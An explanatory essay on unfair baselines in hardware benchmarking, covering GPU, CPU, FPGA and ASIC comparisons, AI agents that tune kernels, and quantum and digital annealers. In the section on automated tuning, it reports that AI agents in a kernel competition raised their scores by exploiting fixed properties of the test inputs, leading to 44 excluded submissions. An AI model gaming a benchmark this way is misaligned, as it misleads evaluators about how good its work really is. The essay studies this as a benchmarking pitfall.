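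IBM had an interest in making its processor look good, but the uneven tuning effort put the CPUs at a disadvantage. The program reached 12.8% of theoretical peak on the GPU, 11.3% on the Xeon and 31.4% on the Power7, and the team believed the CPU versions could still improve. Nobody spent a few more days tuning the Xeon version, which might have narrowed the gap of 7.5.

In the August report, the original program, with one thread and no vector instructions, also ran on the Xeon before any tuning and took 37.26 seconds. Someone who tuned only the GPU version would have measured an 80-fold speedup over that time. After a few hours of tuning the CPU version, the same GPU program is only 7.5 times as fast.

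### The Ninja gap

The Ninja gap is the difference in speed between straightforward code and the best code for the same chip, so named because only a few experts can write the faster version. On a six-core Intel Core i7 X980, a CPU from about the same time as the IBM reports, the best versions of 11 kernels ran on average 24 times as fast as naive C or C++ versions, and up to 53 times as fast.

In a simulation of bodies that attract one another, for example, restructuring the inner loop made the program 1.4 times as fast. Vector instructions sped it up by a further factor of 3.7, threads by 3.1, and cache blocking, which let the threads work more efficiently, by 1.9. The best hand-written code was 1.1 times as fast as the result, and so about 34 times as fast as the original program.

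A gap of this size is enough to produce many of the published GPU speedups. By the ratio formula given earlier, if a GPU is really 2.5 times as fast as a CPU, but its code is fully tuned and the CPU code is 24 times slower than it could be, the GPU will appear 60 times as fast. With a gap of 53, it will appear more than 130 times as fast. These figures are rough, since the Intel study used a CPU with four cores instead of six, and different kernels. The largest claimed speedups, near 1,000, would need either a much worse baseline or a task that suits the GPU far better than most.

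The speed gap between naive and optimized code also grows as chips gain cores and wider vector instructions, because naive code uses neither. The gap averaged a factor of 7 on an older two-core processor. A researcher who reused the same simple CPU program for several years would have compared each new GPU with a program that used a shrinking share of the CPU's capacity.

Programmers can close most of the gap with modest effort. When they added short directives telling a recent compiler where to use threads and vector instructions, the average gap fell from 24 to about 3. Blocking and better data layouts brought it down to 1.3. These changes require some understanding of the hardware, but much less work than writing the expert version by hand. The effort of tuning is therefore a weak excuse for an untuned CPU baseline, at least for kernels like these.

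### Cryptography on CPUs and specialised chips

Large speedups over weakly tuned CPU code still appear in recent work on specialised chips. One example is in fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. It is very slow, and many such programs spend over 90% of their time on the number theoretic transform, an operation that speeds up polynomial multiplication. An ASIC design called RPU performs this transform 545 to 1,485 times as fast as OpenFHE, a widely used software library, does on a 32-core AMD processor.

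Zhang, Fu and Franchetti (2025), in *Towards Closing the Performance Gap for Cryptographic Kernels*, wrote a better CPU version. It splits each 128-bit number into two 64-bit halves that the processor can handle directly, replaces slow divisions with multiplications and shifts, and uses vector instructions to work on eight numbers at once. When both programs run on one core of the same chip, the new version is on average 31.9 times as fast as OpenFHE on an Intel Xeon and 23.2 times as fast on an AMD EPYC. On the Intel chip, better ordinary code made it 13.5 times as fast as OpenFHE even without vector instructions.

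One core running the new program is 3.8 times as fast as the 32 cores in the original comparison, partly because it is on a newer AMD chip. The ASIC's lead over that single core falls to as little as 138 times. The number of cores barely indicates how well the code uses each one, though the original baseline had looked generous because it used a large server processor. OpenFHE is a general library that supports many encryption schemes, and its developers may not have prioritized the speed of this operation.

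In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues project that CPUs could close the rest of the gap. They propose three new vector instructions that AMD and Intel processors do not have. To estimate how fast these would run, they substituted existing instructions of similar speed, which gives a plausible running time but wrong answers. When they tested this method on instructions that do exist, its timing errors stayed below 8%. They then assumed that a 192-core processor would run the program 192 times as fast as one core, and estimated that it would be 2.5 times as fast as RPU. If it ran the program only 48 times as fast as one core, it would take 1.6 times as long as RPU.

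Even the optimistic projection covers only time. A 192-core server chip that matched an ASIC's speed could still use far more energy and silicon, so specialisation could still have a benefit. On the other hand, published times for ASICs and GPUs usually leave out the transfer of data from the CPU, while Zhang and colleagues include all data movement in theirs.

### When the accelerator is the undertuned side

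A new accelerator often has younger software than the CPU it is compared with, and unequal tuning can then hide the accelerator's advantages. The IBM reports give an example. In April, Bordawekar and colleagues also gave their original program to IBM's own compiler, which divided the work among the Power7's cores automatically. The compiled program ran in 1.67 seconds, slightly faster than their hand-written GPU version. The programmers did nothing to make the CPU version parallel, but for the GPU they had to choose how to divide the calculation and where to keep the data. Two of their three ways of adding up the results on the GPU gave wrong answers, because Nvidia's programming tools then supported the necessary operation only for whole numbers.

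Choosing where to keep the data was harder than it sounds. The program reads four lists of numbers, which a programmer can store separately or pack into one, and the GPU can read them directly or through its texture memory. These are the April running times in seconds:

| Storage | Direct reading | Texture memory |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate lists | 2.84 | 3.66 |
| One packed list | 5.43 | 1.75 |

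Suppose a programmer starts with separate lists and direct reading, which takes 2.84 seconds. Packing the lists alone makes the program slower, and so does switching to texture memory alone. A programmer who tried one change at a time would conclude that the program couldn't be made faster and would never find that both changes together take 1.75 seconds. They would then report that the Xeon pair, at 1.82 seconds, clearly beats the GPU.

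The Fermi chip had more kinds of on-chip memory, which gave programmers more ways to write slow code. Bordawekar and colleagues measured run times from 0.465 to 12.52 seconds, a 27-fold range, depending on how the program used these memories. At 12.52 seconds, the GPU would have been much slower than the tuned code on either CPU. A poor choice of algorithm can also slow GPUs more than CPUs. For the kernels used to study the Ninja gap, blocking and better data layouts made an Nvidia C2050 GPU 3.8 times as fast on average, compared with about 2.5 times for a CPU.

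A new chip lacks good libraries at first, so an early test may measure the quality of its software more than that of its hardware. Even a mature platform can support an unusual task poorly, as with capsule networks on GPUs.

A recent comparison between an FPGA and a laptop processor has weaknesses on both sides. Both chips run microGPT, a teaching model with 4,192 parameters that makes up names one letter at a time. naklitechie's *microGPT across the abstraction stack* lists these speeds, counting each letter as one token. All but the FPGA figure are for an Apple M4 Pro generating one stream of text.

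| Version | Tokens per second | Compared with the FPGA |
|---|---|---|
| Python with the NumPy library | 24,223 | 0.46 times |
| FPGA | 53,000 | 1 |
| Compiled code in a web browser | 1,341,206 | 25 times |
| C with vector instructions | 3,820,760 | 72 times |

The FPGA is more than twice as fast as the Apple processor running Python, but 72 times slower than the same processor running tuned C. About 96% of the Python version's time goes to overhead such as checking data types, because the model is so small that each calculation takes very little time. The processor also benefits from fitting the whole model in its fastest cache, which it could not do with a model of ordinary size.

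The C program is evidently well tuned, but the FPGA design may not be. According to Noqta's *University of Toronto Students Burn MicroGPT Onto FPGA*, students built it to make accelerator design easier to learn. It runs at 56.25 million cycles per second, and a single block with 16 parallel lanes does the main calculations. If each lane performs one multiplication per cycle, the block can do 900 million multiplications per second. A token needs roughly one multiplication per parameter, so the circuit could produce at most about 215,000 tokens per second. Reaching that limit would take perfect scheduling and make the design around four times as fast, but still 18 times slower than the C program. To do better, the students would need a larger circuit or a faster clock. The 72-fold gap is therefore between the laptop and one small teaching design, and is weak evidence of what an experienced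 team could achieve on an FPGA.

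## Measuring how much efficiency comes from specialisation

The measured efficiency gap between a specialised chip and a processor depends on specialisation, how well each side was tuned, and the quality of each chip's transistors. A newer manufacturing process gives smaller transistors that switch faster and use less energy, whatever the design. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of specialisation by adding specialised features to a processor in steps, by building the same circuits in two technologies, by dividing out the improvement in transistors, and by measuring how far each program falls short of its hardware's limits.

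### Turning a processor into a video encoder

Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-purpose Chips*, took a chip with four simple general-purpose processors and gradually specialised it for compressing high-definition video in the H.264 format. Before specialisation, the chip needed about 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC for the same task.

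Encoding one frame took about 8.6 billion instructions at roughly 140 picojoules each. Eliminating instruction fetch and decode, the obvious overhead of being programmable, would have improved efficiency by less than a third. Even if the chip had used energy only for its arithmetic units, its energy use would have fallen by only a factor of 20, to about 25 times that of the ASIC.

The team first added features similar to those in many ordinary processors. Vector instructions handled 8 to 18 numbers at once, each processor could start two or three operations per cycle, and new instructions combined common sequences of operations. It then added circuits for particular parts of the encoder. For example, an encoder finds how the picture has moved between frames by comparing a block of 16 by 16 pixels with many positions in an earlier frame. A new unit compared all 256 pixels in one cycle, and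 a special memory shifted the comparison image in one cycle to test the next position.

| Design | Energy efficiency compared with the original | Energy compared with the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Original processors | 1 | 500 times |
| With vector and combined instructions | 10 | 50 times |
| With circuits for each part of the encoder | 160 | 3 times |

Comparing the ASIC with the original chip would overstate the benefit of specialisation, because a general-purpose chip can also get a tenfold gain from vector instructions and code that uses them. For this task, the remaining factor of 50 is a better estimate of what specialisation adds.

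How much each optimisation seems to save depends on the order of the optimisations. The encoder's final stage, which packs the results into as few bits as possible, used only 1.7% of the original energy. Special instructions made this stage 8 times as efficient. Making this change first would have saved about 1.5% of the original energy. If everything else were already 200 times as efficient, the final stage would use nearly 80% of the remaining energy, and the same change would cut that energy by two thirds.

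The team also rewrote the software as it changed the hardware, so part of each gain may come from better code or a better algorithm. But poor code is probably not the main cause of the 500-fold gap. Hameed and colleagues cite a heavily optimised encoder on an Intel Pentium 4 that also used over 500 times as much energy as the ASIC, although it processed smaller frames and its shortcuts made compression 20% less efficient.

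The study covers only one task, which the team chose partly because the ASIC's advantage was so large. Video encoding mostly uses whole numbers of 8 to 16 bits, and arithmetic on these takes so little energy that most of the energy goes to overhead. Floating-point arithmetic, which handles fractions and very large numbers, takes about ten times as much energy per operation, so the same overhead is a smaller share of the total. An ASIC would have little advantage for a program that spends most of its energy reading memory.

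### The same circuits on an FPGA and an ASIC

In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) used 90-nanometre manufacturing processes for both kinds of chip, which removed most of the difference in transistors. They gave the same circuit descriptions to one set of design tools for an Altera Stratix II FPGA and to another that produced an ASIC layout. The tools can interpret a description differently, so the researchers dropped any circuit whose two versions differed by more than 5% in number of registers, the small cells that store intermediate results.

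Circuits that used only the FPGA's programmable logic took up on average 35 times as much silicon as the ASIC versions, ranging from 17 to 54 times. Across the benchmarks, signals took roughly three to four times as long to pass through the FPGA circuits, which used about 14 times as much dynamic power, the power used to switch transistors.

FPGAs also contain ready-made blocks for memory and multiplication, which are much closer to ASICs. Designs that use these blocks have a smaller gap in area between their FPGA and ASIC versions.

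| Parts of the FPGA in use | Average area compared with the ASIC |
|---|---|
| Programmable logic only | 35 times |
| Logic and memory blocks | 33 times |
| Logic and multiplier blocks | 25 times |
| Logic, memory and multiplier blocks | 18 times |

Kuon and Rose estimate that a design using every block on the FPGA would take up only 4.7 times the area of an ASIC. The gap therefore depends heavily on whether a circuit needs the blocks that the FPGA's makers included.

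A separate calculation supports the figure of 35. In a model of another commercial FPGA, the parts that perform logic and store results occupied 3.4% of the area, and the rest made the connections programmable. If an ASIC needed only that 3.4%, the FPGA would be about 29 times as large.

Kuon and Rose had too many circuits to tune each one by hand, so they relied on automated tools and used one common script to translate all the ASIC designs into logic gates. This kept the effort per circuit roughly constant, but the tools may not have come equally close to the best possible layout for FPGAs and ASICs. In earlier work, without the settings that pack the FPGA's logic tightly, they had measured an area gap of a factor of 40 instead of 35. They also ran the FPGA tools five times from different random starting points and kept the fastest result. They don't mention doing the same with the ASIC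 tools, so the FPGA may have had a small advantage.

The two manufacturing processes also came from different companies. The area figures count only the parts of the FPGA that a circuit uses, although a buyer pays for the whole chip. For most circuits, Kuon and Rose had no realistic input data, so they assumed that every wire switched equally often. The ASICs were built from standard blocks, and they cite evidence that fully hand-designed chips tend to be three to eight times as fast as such ASICs. Their ratios measure how much efficiency a chip loses by being rewirable after manufacture, not the gap between an ASIC and a CPU.

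### Dividing out better transistors

When chips come from different years, the newer one usually has better transistors as well as a newer design. Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton University, writing on the blog Computer Architecture Today, divide the reported gain of one accelerator over another into two factors:

reported gain = gain expected from the transistors × specialisation return

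Suppose accelerator A performs twice as many operations per second as accelerator B but has four times as many transistors of the same speed. The transistors alone should have made A four times as fast, so its specialisation return is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, meaning that its designers got half as much performance from each transistor as B's did. To estimate the expected gain for real chips, Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model called Rankine, which uses physical characteristics such as the manufacturing process, chip area and power limit.

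They found that returns from specialisation were still improving in deep learning. In graphics on GPUs, and in video decoding and Bitcoin mining on ASICs, newer chips gained mostly from more and better transistors, and returns from specialisation had grown only modestly in recent years, sometimes not at all.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff explain this by the limited number of good ways to map a fixed calculation onto hardware. Bitcoin mining repeats one fixed function, and the design of mining chips changed little after a few early improvements. Engineers have studied video decoding for three decades, and decoder chips now use similar building blocks. Fuchs and Wentzlaff therefore expect accelerators to hit an "accelerator wall" soon after transistors stop improving.

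The specialisation return is what remains after the division, so it includes more than the chip's design. If programmers doubled the speed of a software library for an unchanged chip, the chip's measured return would double too. The method removes differences in transistors but not in attained fraction, and any error in the model also ends up in the return. The return compares new accelerators with older ones, so a flat return does not mean that specialisation has little value. An ASIC can far outperform a processor on a task even if redesigning the ASIC would bring little further improvement.

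### The roofline bound

The roofline bound derives a theoretical ceiling from two hardware limits:

*t* ≥ max(*W*/*P*, *Q*/*B*)

*t* is the running time, *W* the number of arithmetic operations and *P* the chip's peak rate for operations of that kind. *Q* is the number of bytes the program moves and *B* the rate at which the memory can deliver them. The program can't finish until the arithmetic is done and the data have arrived. A chip can do both at the same time, so the bound is the larger of the two times, not their sum. The name comes from the shape of a graph of the highest possible speed against the number of operations per byte. The line slopes upwards and then levels off.

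Suppose a calculation needs 8 billion operations and moves 2 gigabytes of data.

| | Processor | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic rate, billion operations per second | 100 | 400 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 20 | 40 |
| *W*/*P*, seconds | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| *Q*/*B*, seconds | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shortest possible time, seconds | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Measured time, seconds | 0.50 | 0.10 |
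| Share of the limit reached | 20% | 50% |

The accelerator is five times as fast in practice, but its hardware limit is only twice as high. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from its code, which makes better use of the chip than the other program does of its own. The accelerator's fourfold advantage in arithmetic makes no difference because memory would limit the speed of both programs even if they were perfectly optimised.

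Real programs may not reach the bound, because they rarely overlap arithmetic and data movement perfectly. The bound also applies to only one version of a calculation at a time, because cache blocking lowers *Q* and a better algorithm may lower *W*.

### How far real code is from the limit

*KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied this bound to 76 kernels on a single core of Amazon's Graviton3 processor. The kernels came from two widely used programs for running AI models (ncnn and llama.cpp), a set of example loops by the chip designer Arm, and KleidiAI, a library that Arm tuned by hand. The researchers also had AI agents rewrite each kernel. Each agent started from plain code and had up to 40 steps to compile and test its changes on the real chip.

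| Source of the kernels | Plain code | Expert code | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ncnn | 1.6% | 6.8% | 18.6% |
| llama.cpp | 1.0% | 8.0% | 15.6% |
| Arm's example loops | 17.4% | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| KleidiAI | 1.5% | 42.9% | 30.1% |

The plain code had been compiled at a high optimisation setting, but it would still be a poor CPU baseline for an accelerator. On the ncnn kernels, for example, the best agent's code was about 12 times as fast as the plain code on the same core. An agent's code was also 2.7 times as fast as the experts' ncnn code.

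The agents' gains reflect both their ability and the quality of the expert code they were compared with. They beat the expert version of one llama.cpp kernel by a median factor of 6.0, but that version was only 1.3 times as fast as unvectorised code. Where the experts had achieved a speedup of 25 to 29, the agents reached only 57% to 69% of the experts' speed. Across all the kernels compared, the agents' gains tended to be smaller where the expert code was better (rank correlation −0.69).

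Some of the agents' lead over the libraries has other causes. The ncnn code uses an older set of vector instructions than the agents could use, and a general library has to handle more cases than a kernel written for one configuration. The last column of the table shows the best of 14 combinations of model and harness in each row, which slightly overstates the agents' performance. The KleidiAI result rests on six kernels and is uncertain. The best agent's kernels ran at 0.70 times the speed of the experts' kernels, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.98.

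Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, shows that speedups can vary greatly with the starting point. In a competition, a team of AI agents spent 12 days optimising three kernels of the language model Gemma-4-12B for the RNGD, a new AI accelerator from FuriosaAI. Chun estimated the lower limit on runtime as the time needed just to move the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which corresponds to the *Q*/*B* part of the roofline bound.

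| Kernel | Baseline time compared with the limit | Final time compared with the limit | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention inputs | 4.6 times | 1.22 times | 3.75 |
| Attention output | 14.0 times | 1.25 times | 11.17 |
| Feed-forward block | 21.3 times | 1.11 times | 19.16 |

Each speedup is the first number in its row divided by the second. The speedups differ mainly because the baselines had very different amounts of room for improvement. All three final kernels came about equally close to the limit, even though the agents' speedup on the feed-forward block was five times their speedup on the attention inputs.

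Chun had to measure the limit because simple assumptions about the hardware can be wrong. The chip has two halves, but a test program that only read weights ran 1.47 times as fast on both as on one, not twice as fast. Chun describes the result as a planning reference, not a proven bound, so the kernels may have more room to improve than the table suggests. The baseline times came from an older version of the software and the timing procedure. On the newer version, the unmodified baseline was about 4% slower overall, far too little to explain the speedups.

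### Can automated tuning equalise effort?

The IBM team that compared GPUs and CPUs spent weeks tuning for one and hours tuning for the other. Automated tuning could remove this imbalance, because an evaluator can give the same agent the same number of steps on every system and record what it tried.

Accelerators may need tuning as much as CPUs do. *Autocomp* (Hong, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) used language models to tune code for two designs from Gemmini, an open-source generator of AI accelerators. At each step a model chose one optimisation from a list, wrote the new code and tested it in a simulation that counts every clock cycle. The tuned code ran 5.6 times as fast as the accelerator's own library on matrix multiplication and 2.7 times as fast on convolution, the main operation in many image-recognition networks. It also ran 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as code that experts had tuned by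 hand.

Equal budgets don't bring every system equally close to its best performance, because agents know some hardware better than others. Chun cites a study in which the model GPT-5.2 wrote correct code for 92% of tasks in Nvidia's programming language and for 14% in the language of a less common AI chip. Chun's agents therefore began by writing and checking their own guide to the accelerator. The finished guide had 141 rules about what the accelerator's compiler would accept.

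Huang and colleagues found a clear case in which equal effort gave the wrong ranking. They gave one agent the same budget three times on an Apple M4 chip, allowing a larger set of instructions each time.

| Instructions available | Speed compared with expert code |
|---|---|
| Older vector instructions | 0.141 |
| Also newer vector instructions | 0.059 |
| Also matrix instructions | 0.085 |

Adding instructions can't lower a chip's best achievable speed, since every older program still works. The agent still wrote much slower code when the added instructions were available, because they were unfamiliar and it struggled to use them. Its prompt also restricted it to the newer instruction set, which may have contributed. An evaluator who trusted these scores would conclude that Apple's additions had made the chip worse. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better on this hardware and reached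 94% of expert speed on one matrix kernel, so the size of the bias depends on the agent.

A fixed number of steps can also stop the search too early. One of the models that Huang and colleagues tested on the Graviton3 was 23% to 25% further ahead after 100 steps than after 40, although most of that gain came before step 60. If the result is still far from the roofline bound, an evaluator has reason to think that more steps might help.

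Agents can also raise a score without making the program better. In Chun's competition, they proposed kernels that relied on fixed properties of the test data, such as one input always being 1 or −1. Chun accepted these shortcuts at first, later banned them, and left 44 affected submissions out of the results. The organisers had meanwhile switched to more varied inputs, and Chun's reading is that 6 of the 10 shortcuts would have failed on them.

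Automation is safest where a computer can check every answer. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) studied SAT solvers in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. These programs decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a logical formula, and engineers use them to check circuits and software. A proposed assignment is easy to verify by substituting it into the formula. If a solver reports that none exists, it can supply a proof for a separate program to check.

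The researchers had an AI agent write a new solver from scratch for each of the 189 families of formulas in the Global Benchmark Database, which groups over twenty years of competition submissions by origin. The agent saw 80% of the formulas in a family, and the researchers tested its solver on the rest. Each solver cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce, on average. The researchers compared it with the best of four past competition winners for that family. The specialised solvers were 5 times as fast on average including the time for checking answers, and 12 times as fast without it. They matched or beat the older solvers on 64% of the families.

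This gain comes from exploiting the structure of each family of formulas, and it required no specialised chip because both kinds of solver are software. One specialised solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows that the constraints require more rooks than the rows can hold. The general solvers had benefited from decades of work, so a lack of total effort can't explain why they lost. But that work served many kinds of formula, and spending $37 on adjusting a general solver to one family might have recovered part of the gain. The $37 also excludes the cost of the published research behind the older solvers, which the agent drew on.

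The fair baseline for a chip built to solve one family of formulas is a CPU running a solver written for that family rather than a general one, because such specialised solvers now take little effort to write.

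## Quantum annealers, Ising machines and neuromorphic chips compared with tuned conventional solvers

Some companies already build hardware for one family of optimisation problems. An Ising problem has *N* variables that can each be +1 or −1, and a number *J*ᵢⱼ for each linked pair of variables. Solving it means finding the values that give the lowest energy,

*E* = −Σ *J*ᵢⱼ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ

A positive *J* favours equal values for the two variables, and a negative *J* favours opposite values. With 500 variables there are 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. People can translate many practical problems, such as planning delivery routes, into this form.

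An Ising machine is hardware built to find low-energy answers to these problems. A quantum annealer, such as those made by D-Wave, is an Ising machine whose variables are superconducting circuits (qubits), and it is designed to use quantum effects to reach a low energy. A neuromorphic chip imitates networks of brain cells that send each other brief signals, called spikes. People use these chips to simulate brain tissue and run neural networks.

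These machines are harder to compare with CPUs than GPUs are. In the GPU studies, both chips did essentially the same calculation, but an annealer and a CPU may follow different algorithms. The baseline therefore depends on both which algorithm the tester chooses for the CPU and how good the code is. Both the machines and the CPU solvers also have settings to tune, and most of the methods find the best answer only some of the time.

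### Time to solution

The conventional solver usually compared with a quantum annealer is simulated annealing, which starts from random values and changes one variable at a time. It accepts every change that lowers the energy and some that raise it, so it can escape from an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. It accepts fewer changes that raise the energy as the run goes on.

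Because a run can end at the wrong answer, testers repeat it. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *R* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ᴿ. The time to solution is the time needed to bring this chance down to 1%. If one run takes time *t*, it is

time to solution = *t* × ln(0.01) / ln(1 − *p*)

For runs of 20 microseconds, rounding up to whole runs gives these times:

| Chance of success per run | Runs needed | Time to solution |
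|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| 5% | 90 | 1.8 milliseconds |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 92 milliseconds |

Run length is also a setting to tune. Suppose that 20-microsecond runs succeed 5% of the time, 100-microsecond runs 50% and 2,000-microsecond runs 99%. The times to solution are then 1.8, 0.7 and 2.0 milliseconds. The shortest runs fail too often, and the longest take more extra time than their higher success rate saves.

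### How long runs can imitate a speedup

Quantum machines are still small, so researchers want to know how their advantage changes as problems grow. *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (Rønnow, Wang and colleagues, 2014) defines speedup as *S*(*N*) = *C*(*N*)/*Q*(*N*), where *C*(*N*) is the time a conventional computer takes on a problem of size *N* and *Q*(*N*) is the time the quantum machine takes. If this ratio rises with *N*, a larger quantum machine should do even better against a conventional computer. The paper distinguishes five kinds of speedup, depending on which conventional competitor the quantum machine is compared with.

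| Kind of speedup | Conventional competitor |
|---|---|
| Provable | Every possible algorithm, with a proof that none can do better |
| Strong | The best possible algorithm, even if nobody knows it |
| Quantum speedup, with no adjective | The best available algorithm |
| Potential | A particular algorithm or set of algorithms |
| Limited | A conventional version of the quantum machine's own method |

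A potential speedup is easy to get by choosing a poor competitor, and it can disappear when someone finds a better algorithm.

A badly chosen run length can make the ratio rise even when the competing solver is good. Suppose two solvers perform equally well when each uses the best run length for every problem size. The first uses those run lengths, but the second always uses runs of 1 millisecond.

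| Problem size | First solver, milliseconds | Second solver, milliseconds | Speed of second compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Large | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Very large | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The two solvers are equally fast on very large problems, but someone who tested only the first three sizes would expect the second to be ten times as fast as the first there, because they would see it improve tenfold at each step. On small problems the second solver wasted most of its running time, so its attained fraction rose from 1% to 100% as the problems grew.

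Rønnow and colleagues showed how the choice of run length can bias a comparison between two programs on ordinary computers, simulated annealing and a simulation of quantum annealing. With the best run lengths for both, the simulation of quantum annealing fell further behind as problems got larger. It appeared to be catching up when they fixed its runs at 10,000 steps.

Unused hardware can have the same effect. A 64-variable problem occupies an eighth of a 512-qubit machine, which could have solved eight such problems at once, while a CPU can use all its hardware at any problem size. As problems grow, the quantum machine uses more of its qubits and seems to gain on the CPU. To correct for this, Rønnow and colleagues divide the measured speedup by a factor proportional to *N*, the number of variables.

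### Tests of D-Wave machines

They then compared a D-Wave Two, using up to 503 qubits, with simulated annealing on random problems. The machine's shortest possible run, 20 microseconds, was longer than the best run length for every problem size they tested. If the best run length increases with problem size, these overlong runs should have biased the trend in D-Wave's favour by making its solution time appear to grow too slowly. Its speed relative to simulated annealing still eventually fell as the problems got larger, so the team found no speedup across the whole set, and the overlong runs can't explain that result.

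The D-Wave machine was up to 10 times as fast as simulated annealing on some problems and at least 100 times slower on many others, counting only the time spent annealing. For some problems in one class, its speed relative to simulated annealing increased with problem size. The team called this inconclusive because runs that were longer than necessary could have produced the increase.

The D-Wave machine also had settings to tune. Its circuits reproduced the intended *J* values with errors of about 5%, so the best answer to the problem on the chip was sometimes wrong for the intended problem. Testers can reduce the risk of this by loading several equivalent versions of a problem, in which the errors have different effects. But a 503-variable problem took 16.6 milliseconds to load, so 16 versions took 266 milliseconds. The machine failed to solve many of the problems when testers used one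 version of each. With 16 versions it solved most of them, but the loading time removed most of its advantage in total running time.

In 2013, McGeoch and Wang published results that were more favourable to D-Wave than those of Rønnow and colleagues, who attribute the difference to how the conventional solvers were run. McGeoch and Wang ran general optimisation programs on one CPU core, while Rønnow and colleagues ran code written for these problems on all eight cores. One of their programs also packed 64 copies of a problem together and updated them at once.

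Random problems may not be the best test, so later researchers designed harder ones. Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, built problems with adjustable difficulty and compared a D-Wave Two with several conventional algorithms, including one optimised specifically to compete with the machine. They found no evidence of a speedup on the hardest problems but could not rule one out on some easier ones. Katzgraber, Hamze and colleagues (2015), in *Seeking Quantum Speedup through Spin Glasses*, still called a conclusive speedup elusive, and proposed testing machines on several classes of hard problems instead of one.

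D-Wave has since built much larger machines. Shaglel, Kirsch and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive benchmark of an Ising machine on the Max-Cut problem*, describe a D-Wave report in which its Advantage2 chip, with over 4,400 qubits, was often several orders of magnitude faster than the previous model. This is evidence that annealers have improved, but it does not show how either model would compare with a tuned conventional program. D-Wave also offers a hybrid solver, which combines a quantum annealer with ordinary computers. Shaglel and colleagues cite a test by Oshiyama and Ohzeki on 45 problems that D-Wave had selected. The hybrid solver found the best answer to 22 of them, a conventional chip from Fujitsu to 20, and simulated annealing to 7. These results do not show how much the quantum part of the hybrid solver contributed.

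### Paying for good settings

Rønnow and colleagues found the best run lengths for simulated annealing by trying several on 1,000 problems of each size. They did not count this search in the time to solution. Leaving it out is reasonable for someone who will solve many similar problems, but it understates the time needed by someone who has only one.

Suppose one solver takes 9 seconds to tune and then 1 second per problem, while another needs no tuning and takes 4 seconds per problem. Including tuning time, the untuned solver is faster on a single problem, taking 4 seconds instead of 10. Both take 12 seconds for three problems, and for a thousand the tuned solver is almost four times as fast.

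Bernal Neira, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking the Operation of Quantum Heuristics and Ising Machines*, propose counting a solver's search for good settings as part of the computation it is allowed. A solver may try different settings on the new problem, but must then solve it with whatever computation remains. Alternatively, it can use fixed settings that worked well on earlier problems. The researchers also calculate how well each solver would do if it started with the best settings for each problem. This is impossible in practice, but it gives an upper limit on how well any method of choosing settings could perform.

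Their example compares parallel tempering, a relative of simulated annealing that runs several searches at different temperatures and swaps answers between them, with a simulation of a coherent Ising machine, a device that computes with pulses of light. Each program has four settings to tune. The developers of each program suggested ranges for its settings knowing the size of the test problems but not their type, so they couldn't tailor the ranges to that type. The researchers repeatedly chose settings using 80% of the problems and tested them on the rest.

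On problems with 50 variables, the simulated Ising machine did best if it had at least 10 seconds and used 30% of its time to search for settings. With less time, parallel tempering with fixed settings seemed the better choice for larger problems. Both programs ran on the same conventional computer, so the comparison doesn't measure the speed of a real optical machine. A tester who left out the search time could recommend the wrong solver to someone who needs a quick answer.

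### A digital annealer on the Max-Cut problem

Shaglel and colleagues tested Fujitsu's Digital Annealer, an ASIC that runs a version of simulated annealing and considers changes to all the variables in parallel. They counted its automatic tuning as part of its running time. Four of the seven authors work for Fujitsu.

The task was Max-Cut, which involves dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. It is equivalent to an Ising problem. The problems came from MQLib, a public library that also contains 37 conventional heuristics, programs that look for good answers without guaranteeing the best one. The team kept the 2,125 of its 3,506 problems that were hard enough to time accurately. It did not select them by features such as the pattern of links, which might have favoured the chip.

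Each problem had its own time limit, the time an ordinary server took to complete a simple search from 1,500 random starting points. For each range of size and density, the team chose the heuristic that had done best in an earlier study and ran it with its default settings. Each solver had five attempts at each problem, and the best one counted. In the main comparison, the two generations of the chip had these results against the chosen heuristics:

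| Digital Annealer | Better answer | Same answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation | 511 | 88 | 139 |
| Third generation, automatic scaling | 498 | 142 | 179 |
| Third generation, manual scaling | 566 | 135 | 118 |

The margins were often small. In the last row, half of the annealer's wins were by 0.2% or less.

The heuristics were single-threaded, so they could use only one of the server's 40 cores. The second-generation annealer makes 16 to 128 independent searches in each attempt, so it also benefits more from taking the best of many trials. The team acknowledges that comparing elapsed time favours parallel hardware. It looked for parallel conventional solvers but found none that were public, well documented and reproducible enough. Running 40 copies of each heuristic from different random starting points would have been a simple improvement. The annealer's losses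 to a single core are therefore stronger evidence than its wins, which are only weak evidence that it would beat a CPU using all its cores.

The third-generation system lost on some larger problems because its chip can hold at most 8,192 variables, so it has to split them into pieces. On these larger problems, a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of good answers to make new ones, had a notable advantage. Many other losses were on problems with fractional weights. The chip calculates with whole numbers, and rounding the weights can change the problem it solves.

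The third generation also lost at first to a conventional search program on the denser networks with 4,096 to 8,191 points. The team found that the annealer's software stored the weights at such high precision that it had to split these problems too. Storing the weights as 16-bit numbers let the chip handle each problem whole. In this size range, the annealer's share of wins then rose by 31% on networks of medium density and by 39% on dense ones.

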